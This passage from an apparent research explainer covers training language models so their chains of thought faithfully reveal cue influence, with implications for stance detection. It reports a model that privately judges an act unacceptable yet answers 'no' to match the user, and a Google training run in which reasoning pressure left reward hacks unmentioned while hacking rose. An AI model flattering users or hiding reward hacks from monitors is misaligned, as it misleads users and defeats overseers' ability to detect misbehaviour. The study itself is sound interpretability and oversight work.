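The experiments used logical inference, ethics, law and general knowledge questions, not stance data. For cues, Hase and Potts measured how well the simulator detected their influence. They combined recall, the share of influenced answers it caught, with the false positive rate (*FPR*), the share of uninfluenced answers it wrongly flagged:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - FPR)}$$

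With a recall of 0.64 and a false positive rate of 0.19, the G-mean is √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72. A simulator that flags every answer or no answers scores zero.

CST raised the G-mean of gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. The simulator did about as well as before when it wasn't shown the chains, so the improvement came from the chains. On the logical inference questions, recall reportedly rose from 12% to 87%, with false positives below 3%. That would be a G-mean gain of nearly 60 points, which exceeds the stated maximum of 48, so these figures may come from a different run or calculation.

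In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and says they think the answer is no. Before training, the model answered "no" without citing the user's opinion as a reason. After training, the model called the act unacceptable in its chain of thought, but then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still answered "no". Training did not stop the model from deferring to the user, but it made the deference visible to readers.

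Prompting the models to explain themselves faithfully worked less well than CST. CST beat the best prompt by 25 points for Qwen3-235B and every level of reasoning effort by about 35 points or more for gpt-oss-120b. The most effective prompt described the simulation test, which suggests that the model can partly detect when a cue has determined its answer.

The gains depended on the type of cue and the size of the model. The table gives the G-mean on general knowledge questions.

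| Model and type of cue | Before CST | After CST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, cues for an answer | 34% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B, cues against an answer | 53% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, cues not used in training | 35% | 61% |
| Qwen3-235B, cues not used in training | 35% | 70% |

The failure on cues against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect, matters for stance detection because background knowledge also often rules out a label. For example, knowing that a hashtag is usually sarcastic may rule out "favor" without settling whether the stance is "against" or "none". Hase and Potts used only two-option questions, so ruling out one option always pointed to the other.

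Gains on the related questions were much smaller. On two of the four datasets, the advantage of having the chain grew, from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one and from 1.5 to 3 points on the other. On the remaining two, the simulators improved because the model's answers became more consistent, not because its chains became more informative. There was no improvement on general knowledge questions. Training on either cues or related questions also didn't carry over to the other, so a model trained to mention a professor's opinion when it follows one won't necessarily mention a tweet's dialect when that affects its answer.

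Accuracy fell slightly, usually by 1 to 2 points. Hase and Potts didn't reward correct answers during training, and they suspect that doing so would prevent the drop.

A remaining concern is that the model writes its replacement chains with the result already known, as in reverse chain-of-thought generation. The reward also measures whether the chain helps predict behavior, so a model could learn to report a cue's effect accurately while reaching its answer differently from how the chain describes.

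For stance data, the manifesto statements that Vallejo Vera and Driggers used would be a natural place to start. The altered input would be the same statement with the party name, such as "Greens", removed, and the simulator would have to predict whether the label changes.

### When training acts on the written reasoning

Training can also make chains less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. To estimate the effect of training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google checked a small existing run for signs of reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task.

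The run was "not part of any production model", so the figures don't describe the chains of Gemini 4 Argon, the model the report assesses.

Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, 100 hacks at the start would become 126 at the end. Silent hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would fall only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by counting words about hacking would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

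In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the frequency of words about hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, although the comparison covers only two runs.

The tasks had solutions to grade and were not stance detection, but a stance system could have the same problem. Suppose a developer wants to stop party names from affecting labels and penalizes every chain that mentions a party. The model could avoid the penalty by leaving the name out of its chain while still using it to choose the label. It would be safer to penalize the model for changing its label when only the party name changes, and not to penalize what the chain says.
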